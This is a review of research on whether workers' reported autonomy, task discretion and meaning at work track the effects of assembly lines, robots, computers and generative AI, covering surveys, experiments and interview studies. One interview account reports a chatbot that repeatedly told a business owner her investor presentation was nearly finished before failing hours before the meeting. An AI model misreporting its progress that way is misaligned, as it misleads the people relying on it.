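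Broader definitions of meaningful work do include control. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, identify five aspects of meaningful work and argue that robots could strengthen or weaken each. Only autonomy is directly about agency:

| Aspect | Is it about agency? | The grants officer in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a purpose | No | Small businesses still get help |
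| Social relationships | No | She has more time for her colleagues |
| Exercising skills and self-development | Partly | She gets less practice at judging applications |
| Self-esteem and recognition | No | The council praises her for clearing the backlog |
| Autonomy | Yes | The system picks, and she can object |

Skills are partly about agency because people need them to use whatever control they have. If the officer forgets how to assess an application, she is less able to make good use of her right to overturn the system's picks. The other three aspects matter to her wellbeing, but they could all improve while she lost influence. If a researcher averaged ratings of the five aspects, one-point rises in recognition and relationships would cancel out a two-point fall in autonomy.

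The 2024 British survey shows how common it is to find work meaningful. Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, analysed answers from 5,465 workers, who said how often their job gave them each of three feelings:

| Feeling | Always or most of the time | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| A job well done | Nearly 70% | 6% |
| Doing useful work | About 75% | 5% |
| Belonging | About two-thirds | 11% |

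About one worker in twenty doubted that their work was useful, but only about a third of employees had high task discretion. Many people evidently find their work worthwhile without having much say in it.

Autonomy and meaning at work are related, but not closely. Zhou and colleagues averaged the three answers into an index of meaning from 1 to 5, where 4 means "most of the time". Workers with low task discretion averaged 3.7 and those with high discretion averaged 4.1. The index correlated more strongly with support from managers (0.5) than with discretion (0.3). If one worker in ten moved from high to low discretion, and discretion caused the whole difference in meaning, the national average would fall by 0.04 points (0.1 × 0.4), which slightly better management could easily offset.

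Gallie and colleagues found that task discretion fell especially sharply among care and sales workers between 2017 and 2024. Yet in 2024, workers in caring and leisure occupations had the highest meaning score of any occupational group, at 4.1, while sales and customer service workers were near the bottom, at 3.6. These scores probably reflect the purpose of the jobs more than how much control workers had recently lost, since carers can see whom they help.

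The survey had not included these questions about meaning before, so these figures do not show that meaning held steady as discretion fell. Carers may have found their work even more meaningful in 2017. The results are more useful as a baseline from a fairly early stage of AI adoption. According to WISERD's *Bringing work home*, a summary of the survey by a Welsh research institute, 24% of workers were using AI by the spring of 2024, up from 15% about nine months earlier. If a later survey found that many more people doubted the value of their work, that would be worth investigating, but people could lose a lot of control without any change in these answers.

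### Do other people agree with workers' own ratings?

Descriptive questions are useful only if workers describe their jobs fairly accurately. Hackman and Oldham checked this by asking supervisors to rate the same jobs, and by watching people at work for an hour or two and rating the jobs themselves. They then averaged each group's ratings for each job and calculated how closely the groups agreed:

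| Characteristic | Workers and supervisors | Workers and observers | Supervisors and observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Skill variety | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Task significance | 0.48 | 0.65 | −0.14 |
| Feedback from the job itself | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Agreement was higher for autonomy than for most of the other characteristics. Workers agreed with the observers more than with their own supervisors, perhaps because observers see how a job is actually done, while supervisors know how it is supposed to be done. These correlations come from only 12 to 21 jobs, so they are imprecise. The jobs also ranged from manual to professional work, and it is easier to see that an engineer has more autonomy than a bank clerk than to notice a slight drop in one clerk's autonomy over a year.

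Whitehall II, a study that has followed more than 10,000 British civil servants since the 1980s, tested whether ratings of control at work predict later health. Civil servants rated their own control over their work, and personnel managers independently rated the jobs. Over about five years, people in low-control jobs reported more new heart disease, whether the low rating came from the workers or the managers. The managers' ratings matter because a gloomy person might report both less control and more chest pain, but her gloom would not affect a manager's rating of her job. Summarising research from the Nordic countries and the British civil service, Gallie and colleagues found that among people doing intense work, the risk of cardiac illness was about 30% higher for those with low control than for those with high control.

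This is good evidence that workers' answers about control reflect more than their mood. It is weaker evidence that control itself protects against heart disease, because low-control jobs also tend to be lower-paid and lower-status, and researchers can't fully adjust for these differences. A link with heart disease years later also doesn't show how quickly workers' answers change when their jobs change.

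Workers can also rank jobs correctly and still overstate how much autonomy they all have. In Hackman and Oldham's data, workers rated their autonomy at 4.75 on average and supervisors rated it at 4.70, but observers rated it at 3.84. Part of the gap may be because the three groups did not rate quite the same set of jobs, and because an observer who stays for two hours will miss decisions that a worker makes once a week. But if the observers were right, asking supervisors would not have exposed the workers' error, because supervisors made it too. The correlations between workers' and observers' ratings would not have exposed it either. They would stay the same if a new AI system led every worker to overrate her autonomy by one point.

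## What happened to these measures when earlier technologies arrived?

Decades before AI entered offices, sociologists were asking factory workers how much control they felt they had, and large surveys have since covered the spread of computers and industrial robots. If people reported less control when those technologies took over parts of their work, and did so before jobs or wages fell, that would support using such reports as a warning sign for AI.

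### Assembly lines and automated plants

In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), the American sociologist Robert Blauner argued that factory technology first takes control away from workers and later gives some of it back. A printer in a craft workshop does a whole job and decides how to do it. A worker on a car assembly line repeats one operation at the speed of the line. In an oil refinery, the equipment runs continuously, and workers monitor a large part of the process and step in when something goes wrong. Blauner expected alienation to be low in the print shop, high on the assembly line and lower again in the refinery. He divided alienation into powerlessness, meaninglessness, social isolation and self-estrangement, which roughly means finding nothing of oneself in one's work.

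Blauner's evidence fitted the theory, but it was thin. In *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a 1965 review of Blauner's book, Hausknecht reports that Blauner reanalysed a 1947 survey of job attitudes and added case studies of particular industries. Car assembly workers were the most alienated and printers the least, while refinery workers were less alienated than common sense would suggest. Hausknecht thought Blauner was too enthusiastic about automation on the basis of one case, and objected that Blauner's definition of alienation left out workers' lack of influence over company policy and the conditions of their employment. For example, a refinery worker might have a lot of control over the equipment but no say in whether the refinery closed.

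Blauner concluded that textile workers who tended machines showed relatively little self-estrangement, apparently because their traditional communities had not led them to expect control over their work. This is a problem for using such answers as a warning sign, because people who never expected control may not report that they lack it.

Shepard's 1968 doctoral thesis, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, tested the theory more directly by comparing craftsmen and assembly workers in the car industry with workers who monitored equipment in an oil refinery. Eight questions measured powerlessness, including one about whether workers could change how fast they worked. Other questions covered how well they understood how their job connected to other people's, and whether promotion depended on merit.

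| Workers who scored high on | 117 craftsmen | 96 assembly workers | 92 refinery monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | 19% | 93% | 43% |
| Not seeing how their job fits in | 42% | 73% | 34% |
| Believing that promotion ignores merit | 52% | 63% | 36% |

All three rows fit the pattern Blauner predicted. But a "high" score only means one in roughly the upper half of this sample, so the 93% shows that assembly workers felt less control than the others, not that they felt none. The bottom row suggests that the employer matters as well as the technology, because craftsmen and assembly workers did very different jobs, yet both were more doubtful about promotion than the refinery workers.

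Shepard questioned each worker once. His results held up in separate checks for age, education and income, but refineries and car plants may differ in many other ways. *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation* (Haddad and Senter, 2017) used a broader survey of 1,455 employed Americans from 1972–73 and found qualified support for Blauner. The type of technology had a moderate effect, weaker than the effects of workers' personal characteristics and circumstances.

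Harry Braverman's rival theory, published in 1974, held that managers use new technology to take the thinking out of shop-floor jobs and to tell workers what to do, how and at what speed (as summarised by Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, 2016, in *The determinants of skills use and work pressure*). On this view, managers could control workers in a refinery as tightly as on an assembly line if they wanted to. Later tests did not settle the dispute. One study of blue-collar workers seemed to contradict the Marxist prediction of growing alienation, but Vallas and Yarrow (1987) replied in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation* that the study had important limitations.

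Blauner and Shepard compared different workers instead of following the same ones as their factories changed. Their evidence therefore cannot show whether workers began to feel powerless before or after any change in jobs or pay, which is the main gap in using it to judge whether these measures give early warning.

### Robots in European industry

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) came closer to measuring change. It combined counts of industrial robots from 2005 to 2020 with surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries, conducted in 2010, 2015 and 2021. The researchers calculated how many robots firms in each industry and country had added per 10,000 workers over a four-year period ending the year before each survey. They always divided by the size of the workforce in 2000, so that job cuts would not look like an increase in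 robots.

The autonomy score came from three descriptive questions about whether workers could choose or change their methods, their speed and the order of their tasks. The other scores covered meaningfulness, competence and relatedness.

Comparing industries that added many robots with those that added few could mislead. A manufacturer in financial trouble might buy robots and also tighten its control over staff, so autonomy would fall even if the robots had no effect. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which helps predict how many robots an industry adds but should not affect its workers' answers in any other way. They chose robot adoption by the same industry in the other countries. If carmakers in the rest of Europe install robots, French carmakers probably will too, because the technology has improved for all of them. The researchers estimated the effect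 using only the part of an industry's adoption that this variable predicts, which excludes the troubles of particular firms.

The method fails if something else affects the same industry in every country. Foreign competition, for example, might lead carmakers everywhere to buy robots and also to speed up the work. The researchers call their key assumption untestable, but the results changed little when they accounted for how easily firms could move an industry's work abroad. The method also doesn't deal with workers choosing their industries, and people who care a lot about autonomy may avoid factories full of robots.

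These were the estimated effects of doubling robotisation. The researchers scaled each score to average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so a 1% fall is half a point, or 0.05 standard deviations.

| Score | Change | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1.0% | −0.05 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.9% | −0.045 |
| Competence | −0.6% | −0.03 |
| Relatedness | −0.3% | −0.015 |

The results for competence and relatedness varied more with the researchers' methods. Even the effect on autonomy is only a quarter of the size psychologists conventionally call small. The standard deviations are a better guide than the percentages because the average of 50 is arbitrary. If the researchers had set it at 100 with the same spread, the same fall in autonomy would have been 0.5%.

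Nikolova and colleagues argue that the effects add up. They calculate that if the food industry had as many robots per worker as the car industry, an increase of about 750%, autonomy would fall by 7.5% and meaningfulness by 6.8%. They got these figures by multiplying the effect of a 100% increase by 7.5. But their statistical model uses something close to a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 robots to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. An increase of 750% is about three doublings, so a loss of around 3% in each score would fit the model better. The estimate is also based on newly added robots, but the projection applies it to the total number of robots.

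Effects of this size would be a poor warning sign if researchers looked only at the average worker. Robot numbers rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, or about 2.3 doublings, which implies that autonomy fell by roughly 0.11 standard deviations in 15 years. On a seven-point question with a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about 0.01 points a year. Nikolova and colleagues describe the scores as rather stable over time within industries. They could find an effect only by comparing industries that had added robots at different rates.

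People with repetitive tasks accounted for the whole fall in autonomy, and working with a computer offset that fall, perhaps because these workers controlled the machine. Meaningfulness fell by about the same amount whatever people's tasks, skills, age or sex.

Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy where a robot that stored and dispensed medicines had opposite effects on different staff. Pharmacists gained time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to find and fetch the medicines, now loaded them into the robot, following its instructions on where to put each one. The robot often jammed, and only the technicians were allowed to repair it, even when the assistants knew how. The technicians felt more competent and gained status. A survey that averaged the three groups could easily hide the assistants' loss.

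The 2021 results complicate matters further, because robots seemed to increase autonomy that year. Workers may have adapted, or the change may come from the survey itself. During the pandemic, interviewers phoned people instead of visiting them, and 54% of the sample had a university-level education, compared with about 30% in the earlier surveys. A warning based on these figures would have stopped in 2021, and nobody could have told whether the danger had passed or the survey had reached different people.

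Nikolova and colleagues did not test whether autonomy fell before jobs or wages. Each survey sampled different people and excluded anyone who had already lost their job. Other studies they cite suggest that pay and autonomy can move in opposite directions, since robots raised wages for men and women across 20 European countries. But in the Netherlands, robots reduced the wages of workers with routine tasks, a group similar to the one that lost autonomy in the European surveys. This suggests that the same kinds of workers lost both pay and autonomy, but it does not show which they lost first.

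### Task discretion and computers in Britain

The changes in Britain were much larger. *Changing Patterns of Employee Involvement* (Gallie, Felstead and Green, 2002) compares three national surveys in which employees answered the same four questions about task discretion.

| Employees with "a great deal" of influence over | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard they work | 71% | 64% | 51% |
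| Which tasks they do | 42% | 33% | 31% |
| How they do them | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Quality standards | 70% | 51% | 52% |

The four answers fell at different times. Influence over quality dropped before 1997 and then held steady, while influence over effort fell mostly after 1997. The average score on all four questions, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 2.43 to 2.25 and then to 2.18. According to Gallie and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 survey, discretion then stayed level until 2012, after which the share of employees with high discretion fell from 44% to 34%.

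Computers spread over the same decades, but they may not explain the decline in discretion. Henseke, Davies and colleagues report in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that the share of British workers who considered computers essential or very important to their job rose from 45% in 1997 to 78% in 2024. But in 1997, employees who used computers had more discretion than those who did not, and the more complex their use, the more discretion they tended to have.

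Gallie and colleagues found that discretion fell by 0.06 points between 1997 and 2001, and by 0.13 points when they compared people with similar jobs and characteristics. The same kind of job therefore allowed less discretion than it had four years earlier, so the fall was not caused by more people doing jobs that had always allowed little. The workforce was becoming more skilled, which should have raised discretion and so made the overall fall smaller.

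The fall was concentrated in certain groups. Discretion dropped from 2.48 to 2.23 among professionals, and from 2.26 to 2.08 among people who used computers for simple procedures, such as printing invoices. This left the second group with little more discretion than people who used no computer. Discretion also fell sharply in construction, public administration and health. Once the analysis accounted for these groups, no general decline remained.

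Gallie, Felstead and Green conclude that managers had probably changed how they treated these employees. They suggest that employers increasingly used simple computer systems to monitor and control work. If so, computers contributed to the loss of discretion, but only because of how managers used them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from who lost discretion and did not observe what managers did. It also explains the loss among professionals less well, because that loss was separate from the one among routine computer users.

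Targets and appraisals are another possible cause of the fall in discretion. Between 1997 and 2001, more employees said that reports and appraisals helped to determine how hard they worked. But these employees had fairly high discretion, at 2.29, compared with 2.15 for those who named their supervisor and 1.98 for those who named a machine or assembly line. When the researchers accounted for other features of the job, appraisals made no significant difference, while supervisors and machines still reduced discretion. So the spread of appraisals doesn't explain the fall well, although a survey question about effort may not capture all the ways targets affect a job.

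Outsourcing could also have reduced discretion, for instance if a hospital hired a cleaning company whose contract specified every task. Gallie, Felstead and Green did not test this hypothesis. Felstead and colleagues mention researchers who blame cost-cutting and the movement of work abroad for worse jobs in general, but their evidence comes from case studies of industries such as call centres and retail. There is little direct evidence on whether outsourcing reduced task discretion in Britain.

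Employees' influence over wider decisions at work rose in the 1990s, while their control over daily tasks fell. The share who thought they would have quite a lot or a great deal of say in a decision that changed how they did their job rose from 32% in 1992 to 36% in 2001. Changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as higher skills, accounted for this rise. A survey that asked only about such decisions would have shown an improvement and missed the loss of control over daily tasks.

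### Computers across Europe

*The Effect of Computer Use on Job Quality* (Menon, Salvatori and Zwysen, 2018) tested the effect of computers more directly in 15 European countries from 1995 to 2015. Over that period, the share of workers who used computers rose from about 40% to just over 60%. The study measured discretion with the same three questions about order, methods and speed that the robot study later used.

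Average discretion fell by 0.1 standard deviations in the first decade and had almost recovered by 2015. That near-recovery conceals a decline among both computer users and non-users:

| Group | Change in discretion, 1995–2015 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Workers who did not use computers | −0.13 |
| Workers who used computers | Less than 0.05 lower |
| All workers | About −0.01 |

Discretion declined among both computer users and other workers, but the overall average barely moved because computer users had more discretion to begin with and their share of the workforce grew. Anyone who monitored only the average would have missed both declines.

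Firms may have given computers to people who already had more discretion, so these figures do not show that computers increase it. Menon and colleagues therefore grouped workers by country and occupation, such as clerks in Greece, and followed each group over time. In groups where computer use rose more, discretion tended to rise more or fall less. They estimated that discretion would have fallen by 0.18 standard deviations if computer use and the make-up of the workforce had stayed the same, and that the spread of computers offset about 0.12 of that fall.

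Menon and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, the growth of computer use in similar occupations in other countries. They reasoned that computers spread mainly because their price fell, which happened everywhere. With this method, they estimated that computers raised discretion by 0.11 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the details. They conclude that discretion fell despite the spread of computers, and they found no type of occupation in which computer use was associated with a loss of discretion.

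This result and the British finding about routine computer users can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The European study counts an engineer who designs bridges on a computer and a clerk who follows prompts on a screen as the same kind of user. If the engineer gains more than the clerk loses, computers will appear beneficial on average. Menon and colleagues also warn that people whose work a computer controls may not say that they use one. A fast-food cook who makes whatever appears on a monitor might answer no, and her loss of discretion would then be counted among the non-users. The study is therefore better evidence about people who use computers as tools than about people who take instructions from them.

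Much besides computer use affects discretion, as Greece shows. By 2015 Greek professionals and clerks had nearly caught up with other Europeans in computer use, but they still reported unusually little control over their work. Menon and colleagues could not test what else had pushed discretion down across Europe. They point to changes in how firms organise work, and cite earlier researchers who favoured "management culture" as the explanation for the decline in Britain.

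A falling trend is therefore weak evidence against whichever technology is spreading at the time. The same caution applies to AI and the latest British figures, since discretion was already falling between 2012 and 2017, before ChatGPT existed. Henseke and colleagues found that by 2024 AI use was concentrated in highly paid jobs and relatively rare in health and other public services, whereas care workers were among those whose discretion had fallen most. AI may have contributed in some jobs, since discretion also fell among highly skilled workers.

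### Did discretion fall before jobs did?

Neither Menon and colleagues nor Gallie, Felstead and Green tested whether discretion changed before employment or wages did. We can make a rough comparison for Britain, however, because workers in the surveys also reported whether jobs had been cut in their line of work over the previous five years. The table shows these answers alongside the trend in task discretion and the average yearly growth in the share of workers who considered computers essential or very important.

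| Period | Task discretion | Growth in importance of computers (percentage points a year) | Workers reporting job cuts, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | Level | 1.9 | 30% to 30% |
| 2006–2012 | Level | 0.5 | 30% to 41% |
| 2012–2017 | Fell | 0.5 | 41% to 33% |
| 2017–2024 | Fell | 1.4 | 33% to 29% |

The first row's figure for computers is an average for 1997 to 2006, and the next two rows share an average for 2006 to 2017, so the table can't show short-term changes. Even so, discretion does not closely follow the growth of computers. It held steady during some of the fastest growth and fell between 2012 and 2017, when growth was slow.

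Discretion would also have been a poor early warning of job cuts. It fell sharply in the 1990s, but reports of cuts were no more common in 2006 than in 2001. They then jumped to 41% by 2012, although discretion had been level for a decade. When discretion fell again, reports of cuts became less common.

Henseke and colleagues attribute the jump in 2012 mainly to the aftermath of a recession, so this is not a fair test of whether discretion can warn of technological change. They also found that in 2017, workers whose organisations had introduced new technology were nearly 20% more likely to report job cuts, but by 2024 the difference had almost disappeared. Discretion fell in the years before both surveys, so it did not track whether employers were using technology to replace people.

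Less task discretion is also a loss for workers, whether or not job cuts follow. If British workers' answers were accurate, many of them had less say over their work in 2024 than in 2012, while reports of job cuts suggested that conditions were improving. In that case the survey detected a loss that employment figures missed, but only as it happened. The comparison leaves out wages, and its surveys are five to seven years apart, so it can't show whether discretion changed months before or after some other indicator.

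### Following the same people over time

Felstead and colleagues analysed answers from 908 British employees who took part in both 2012 and 2014, which let them track how each person changed. Surveys that question new people each time cannot do this. Comparing each person with herself also cancels out temperament, since someone who is gloomy by nature probably gives gloomy answers both times. More than three-quarters of the employees still had the same job with the same employer, so changes in their answers would mostly reflect changes in the work and not a move to a new job. But Felstead and colleagues studied how computers, teamwork and involvement in decisions affected people's use of their skills and the pressure they were under. They did not study sense of control as an outcome.

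The American sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler studied how work changes people's outlook by interviewing employed men in 1964 and again in 1974. They concluded that jobs that let people direct their own work promote a more self-directed view of themselves and of society, while jobs that prevent this promote a more conformist view. The men's outlook also affected the kind of work they went on to do. Kohn and Schooler had to rely on a statistical model to separate the two effects, and they studied only men.

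If their conclusion is right, losing control over their tasks can eventually weaken people's general belief in their own agency. That would support expecting answers about task discretion to change sooner than answers about life as a whole, but two interviews ten years apart cannot show how much sooner.

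## What does working with AI do to people's sense of agency?

Most studies of earlier technologies compared different workers, so they could not show whether a new machine had changed anyone's sense of control. Researchers who study AI can instead run experiments that randomly give a chatbot to some people and not others. In most experiments that measured sense of control, people felt less in control when they did a task with AI. But people who use AI every day often say it makes them more able to shape their lives.

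### Control during a task

The largest set of experiments is by Wu and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). More than 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as brainstorming or drafting an email, with or without generative AI. They rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom. The team reports in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* that AI immediately improved the quality and efficiency of people's work.

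When participants then moved on to another task, those who switched from AI to working alone felt more in control, and those who switched from working alone to AI felt less in control, according to Dataconomy (2025). But the people who stopped using AI also became 11% less motivated and 20% more bored, according to Fortune (2025). Their next piece of work was no better than that of people who had never used AI, and sometimes slightly worse.

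People's sense of control changed as soon as AI took over part of the work, so it responds quickly enough to serve as an early warning. It also recovered as soon as the AI was removed, so these experiments do not show that people came to doubt their control over anything beyond the task. Motivation would be a poor substitute measure because it fell when people stopped using AI and regained their sense of control. A manager tracking motivation might conclude that working without AI was the problem. Motivation also fell when people switched from working alone to using AI, so some of the drop may come from having to do a second task.

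People may feel differently about AI when they have chosen to use it. Maisch, Bipp and Walczok (2026), in *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, randomly assigned German workers to three groups and analysed the answers of 505. Each person picked four tasks to add to a new job and then wrote an advertisement for it. One group had to work without aids, another had to use ChatGPT, and the third could use it or not. Everyone then rated the work from 1 to 5:

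| | No ChatGPT | Had to use ChatGPT | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make their own decisions | 3.45 | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Could choose their own methods | 3.15 | 2.48 | 3.79 |
| Had a lot of information to process | 2.67 | 2.28 | 2.47 |
| Had too much to do | 2.36 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Enriching tasks picked for the new job (out of 4) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.68 |

Being told to use ChatGPT lowered people's sense that they could make their own decisions by 0.76 standard deviations, close to what psychologists call a large effect. People who could choose whether to use it felt about as free as those who worked alone. But the average for the group with a choice includes anyone who decided to ignore ChatGPT, so it does not prove that using it voluntarily leaves people's sense of control intact.

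It is also unclear what people were rating. Their answers about decisions and about methods correlated at 0.78, so some may have been objecting to being told whether to use ChatGPT rather than noticing that it had decided things for them. Maisch and colleagues also excluded 30 people who had used an AI model against instructions and 17 who had not used ChatGPT as instructed. People who ignore instructions probably feel freer than those who follow them, so excluding them may have made both groups' averages too low.

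The group that felt least free also made the worst choices, by this measure. Among individuals, though, feeling free correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of enriching tasks, so one worker's rating is weak evidence of how well she decided. The experiment used GPT-5 nano, a small model, and a better one might have improved people's choices without making them feel freer.

The instruction reduced felt freedom more among people who said they needed autonomy at work. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of that need, the drop was 0.37 points larger. If such people quit jobs where AI is compulsory, the average sense of control in those jobs could rise even though no individual worker's had risen.

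Both sets of experiments were too short to show whether people get used to working this way. Kares et al. first studied 40 professional software developers who did a programming task with ChatGPT, some of them with advice on writing prompts. Using ChatGPT was associated with feeling less control, responsibility and enjoyment, with or without the advice. In a second study, 18 psychology graduate students did writing and data analysis tasks with and without ChatGPT over 13 weeks, while being trained to use it. The students also felt less control and responsibility when they used ChatGPT.

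This is the best evidence that the effect outlasts people's first encounter with AI, but the study had only 18 students. A sample that small can reliably reveal only a fairly large effect, and the students may not resemble other workers. The study also compared tasks done with and without ChatGPT, so it does not show that the students felt less in control as the weeks passed.

### Copying and collaborating

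Other experiments varied how people used the AI. In Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, the university describes an experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. They did a writing task suited to their occupation. Some wrote alone, some worked on their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted what it produced. Everyone then did a second task without AI. The people who had copied and pasted differed from those who had written alone:

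| Rating | After the first task | After the second task, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the result | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting fall reported |
| Confidence in doing such work without AI | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaningfulness | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result | Up to 29% higher | Large drop; satisfaction 21% lower |

People who had collaborated with the AI gave about the same ratings as those who wrote alone. With roughly 90 people in each group, though, a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations could easily go undetected, so collaboration may still have lowered the ratings slightly.

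The experiment did not measure control directly, but it shows that two plausible warning signs can give conflicting results. After the first task, people who had copied and pasted enjoyed their work more but thought less of their own ability. A staff satisfaction survey that day would have missed the loss of confidence. Penn State suggests that the losses cannot be easily undone, but the experiment lasted only 20 to 30 minutes and cannot show this. A week of ordinary work might have restored people's confidence.

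Collaboration probably differs because it involves more of what makes people feel that something is theirs. According to *Owning what one did not make*, this feeling develops when people control a thing, get to know it closely and put something of themselves into it. People do very little of this when they paste in a finished text, and much more when they question a draft and rewrite half of it. The review *The convergence paradox* likewise concludes that people feel less ownership of text they produce with AI, even when they formally claim authorship, and that the feeling returns only as they invest more in the work.

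*Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* found the same pattern in copywriting. The more of the work AI did, the less effort and ownership people reported. Among those who shared the work with AI, people who spent longer on it felt more ownership (correlation of 0.40). The extra time may not have caused this, because people who cared more about the text may have chosen to spend longer on it. In a separate experiment with 408 people, *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had a smaller negative effect on ownership and meaning among people who were already satisfied with their jobs. A survey of satisfied staff might therefore understate the effect.

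Who leads the work seems to matter too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece. When AI did the planning, drafting and editing and people mainly confirmed or rejected the result, they were less satisfied and the writing was worse. The three methods took about the same time, so time spent on the piece does not explain the lower satisfaction. By autumn, the grants officer has much the same role as the people who mainly confirmed or rejected the AI's work.

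In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails in three ways: writing the reply themselves, writing a prompt for the AI, and answering the AI's questions before it wrote the reply. They felt the least agency and control when they answered questions, although the content still came from them. The test statistics imply that only 12 people took part, but they ranked the three methods in almost the same order as one another.

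These results suggest that people notice when they are following AI's lead, but may not mind, or even notice, when it narrows their options. In interviews reported in the Journal of Management Studies, employees became sceptical when AI dictated workflows or overruled their judgement, but welcomed it when it filtered information. Yet filtering took away most of the grants officer's influence.

### Being told that AI did the work

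People's ratings can also change when their influence stays the same. Nikolova, who also led the study of industrial robots in Europe, ran an experiment with Milanova and Wang within national surveys of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people (*When AI Does the Work*, 2026). Participants learned that many people drink too little water, and rated how meaningful it would be to help choose a slogan for a health campaign. All of them then judged the same three slogans, but half the participants read that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half that AI-powered marketing software had. Finally, participants rated the task's meaning again and could offer a slogan of their own.

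The AI label lowered ratings of meaning by about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.05 standard deviations. Measured by each person's change in rating, the fall was 0.07 standard deviations. Neither effect was significant in either country alone. When Nikolova and colleagues combined the countries, only the second estimate was significant at the 5% level. Judging slogans lowered meaning more than the label did. Among Dutch participants who thought a person had written the slogans, meaning fell by 0.47 points between the first rating and the second.

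The label had a clearer effect on effort, reducing the share of people who offered their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points, from roughly 27%. Nearly all of the drop came from the Netherlands, where the share fell by over 4 points, compared with less than 1 in the United States, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. An earlier experiment that Nikolova and colleagues describe found the opposite. People who thought ChatGPT had written a short story typed about 19% more words in a follow-up task, but the task included only those who had agreed to do extra work.

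Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people see less point in their own contribution once AI has done the creative part. But participants also rated the slogans as worse when they thought AI had written them, so they may instead have seen less point in helping the campaign because they expected it to fail.

Both groups had the same influence over the campaign, so anyone who took the fall in meaning as a sign of lost influence would have raised a false alarm. The fall was small, but about as large as the fall the European robot study estimated for a doubling of robotisation. A firm that started labelling documents as AI-drafted might lower its staff's ratings of meaning without changing anything else about their jobs.

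### How daily users describe their agency

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people about the effects of using AI over a long period. The researchers, many of them at Google's Jigsaw unit, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve of them gave a second interview, and some had a friend or relative join them so the researchers could compare accounts.

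Most often, participants said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues distinguish this feeling of capacity from the sense of agency over a particular action. They sort the gains into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Liam identified a door part from a photo and fixed the door |
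| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar discussed philosophy to organise his thoughts |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela calmed down enough to see a situation clearly |
| Relational | Get on with other people | Teddy analysed someone's personality before an interview |
| Structural | Deal with and shape institutions | Koh learned enough about autism to judge his son's clinicians |

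Structural gains were the least common, and they mostly helped people navigate institutions rather than change them. Participants generally did not feel that AI gave them influence over government, the labour market or the technology itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. So the same people could report more control over their own lives but the same or even less control over institutions. But the researchers did not interview participants before those participants started using AI, and they may have felt powerless over institutions long before then.

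People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela had several jobs and little support from family or friends, and used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, who worked in the semiconductor industry, already felt in control of his life and noticed no change. If this pattern holds more widely, reported agency would rise most among the people who rely on AI most and have the fewest alternatives if it fails.

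Failures did little to change people's minds. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Her judgement may have been sensible, but it also means that people's sense of agency may not fall when a system fails them.

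Some of the gains were real, such as Liam's repaired door, though others are harder to check. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed that AI had sped up her career and raised her pay, but she might have done as well without it. Several participants worried that they were losing abilities even as they felt more capable. Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues accept that some gains may be illusory or short-lived, and that their sample does not represent the public. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research, though 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT.

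### How both sets of results can hold

Charmaine used AI to draft emails, one of the tasks on which Wu and colleagues found that people felt less in control. She may well have felt less control over the wording too, but she thought that her colleagues respected her more because of the emails, and that she had more choices in life as a result. Similarly, a café owner who asks a chatbot to write a grant appeal might have little say in how the letter turns out, but gain a chance of getting money that she would not otherwise have applied for. Someone's control over a task and what they can do in life can therefore change in opposite directions, so a question about one doesn't measure the other.

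The studies also cover very different lengths of time. Most experiments measured feelings minutes after a task, while the interviews covered months of use. In an experiment with 444 professionals that Nikolova and colleagues summarise, access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction at first, but the effect was gone two weeks later. A drop in felt control might fade too, although it didn't in the 13-week student study. Long use also gives people time to learn which tasks AI helps with and stop using it for the rest.

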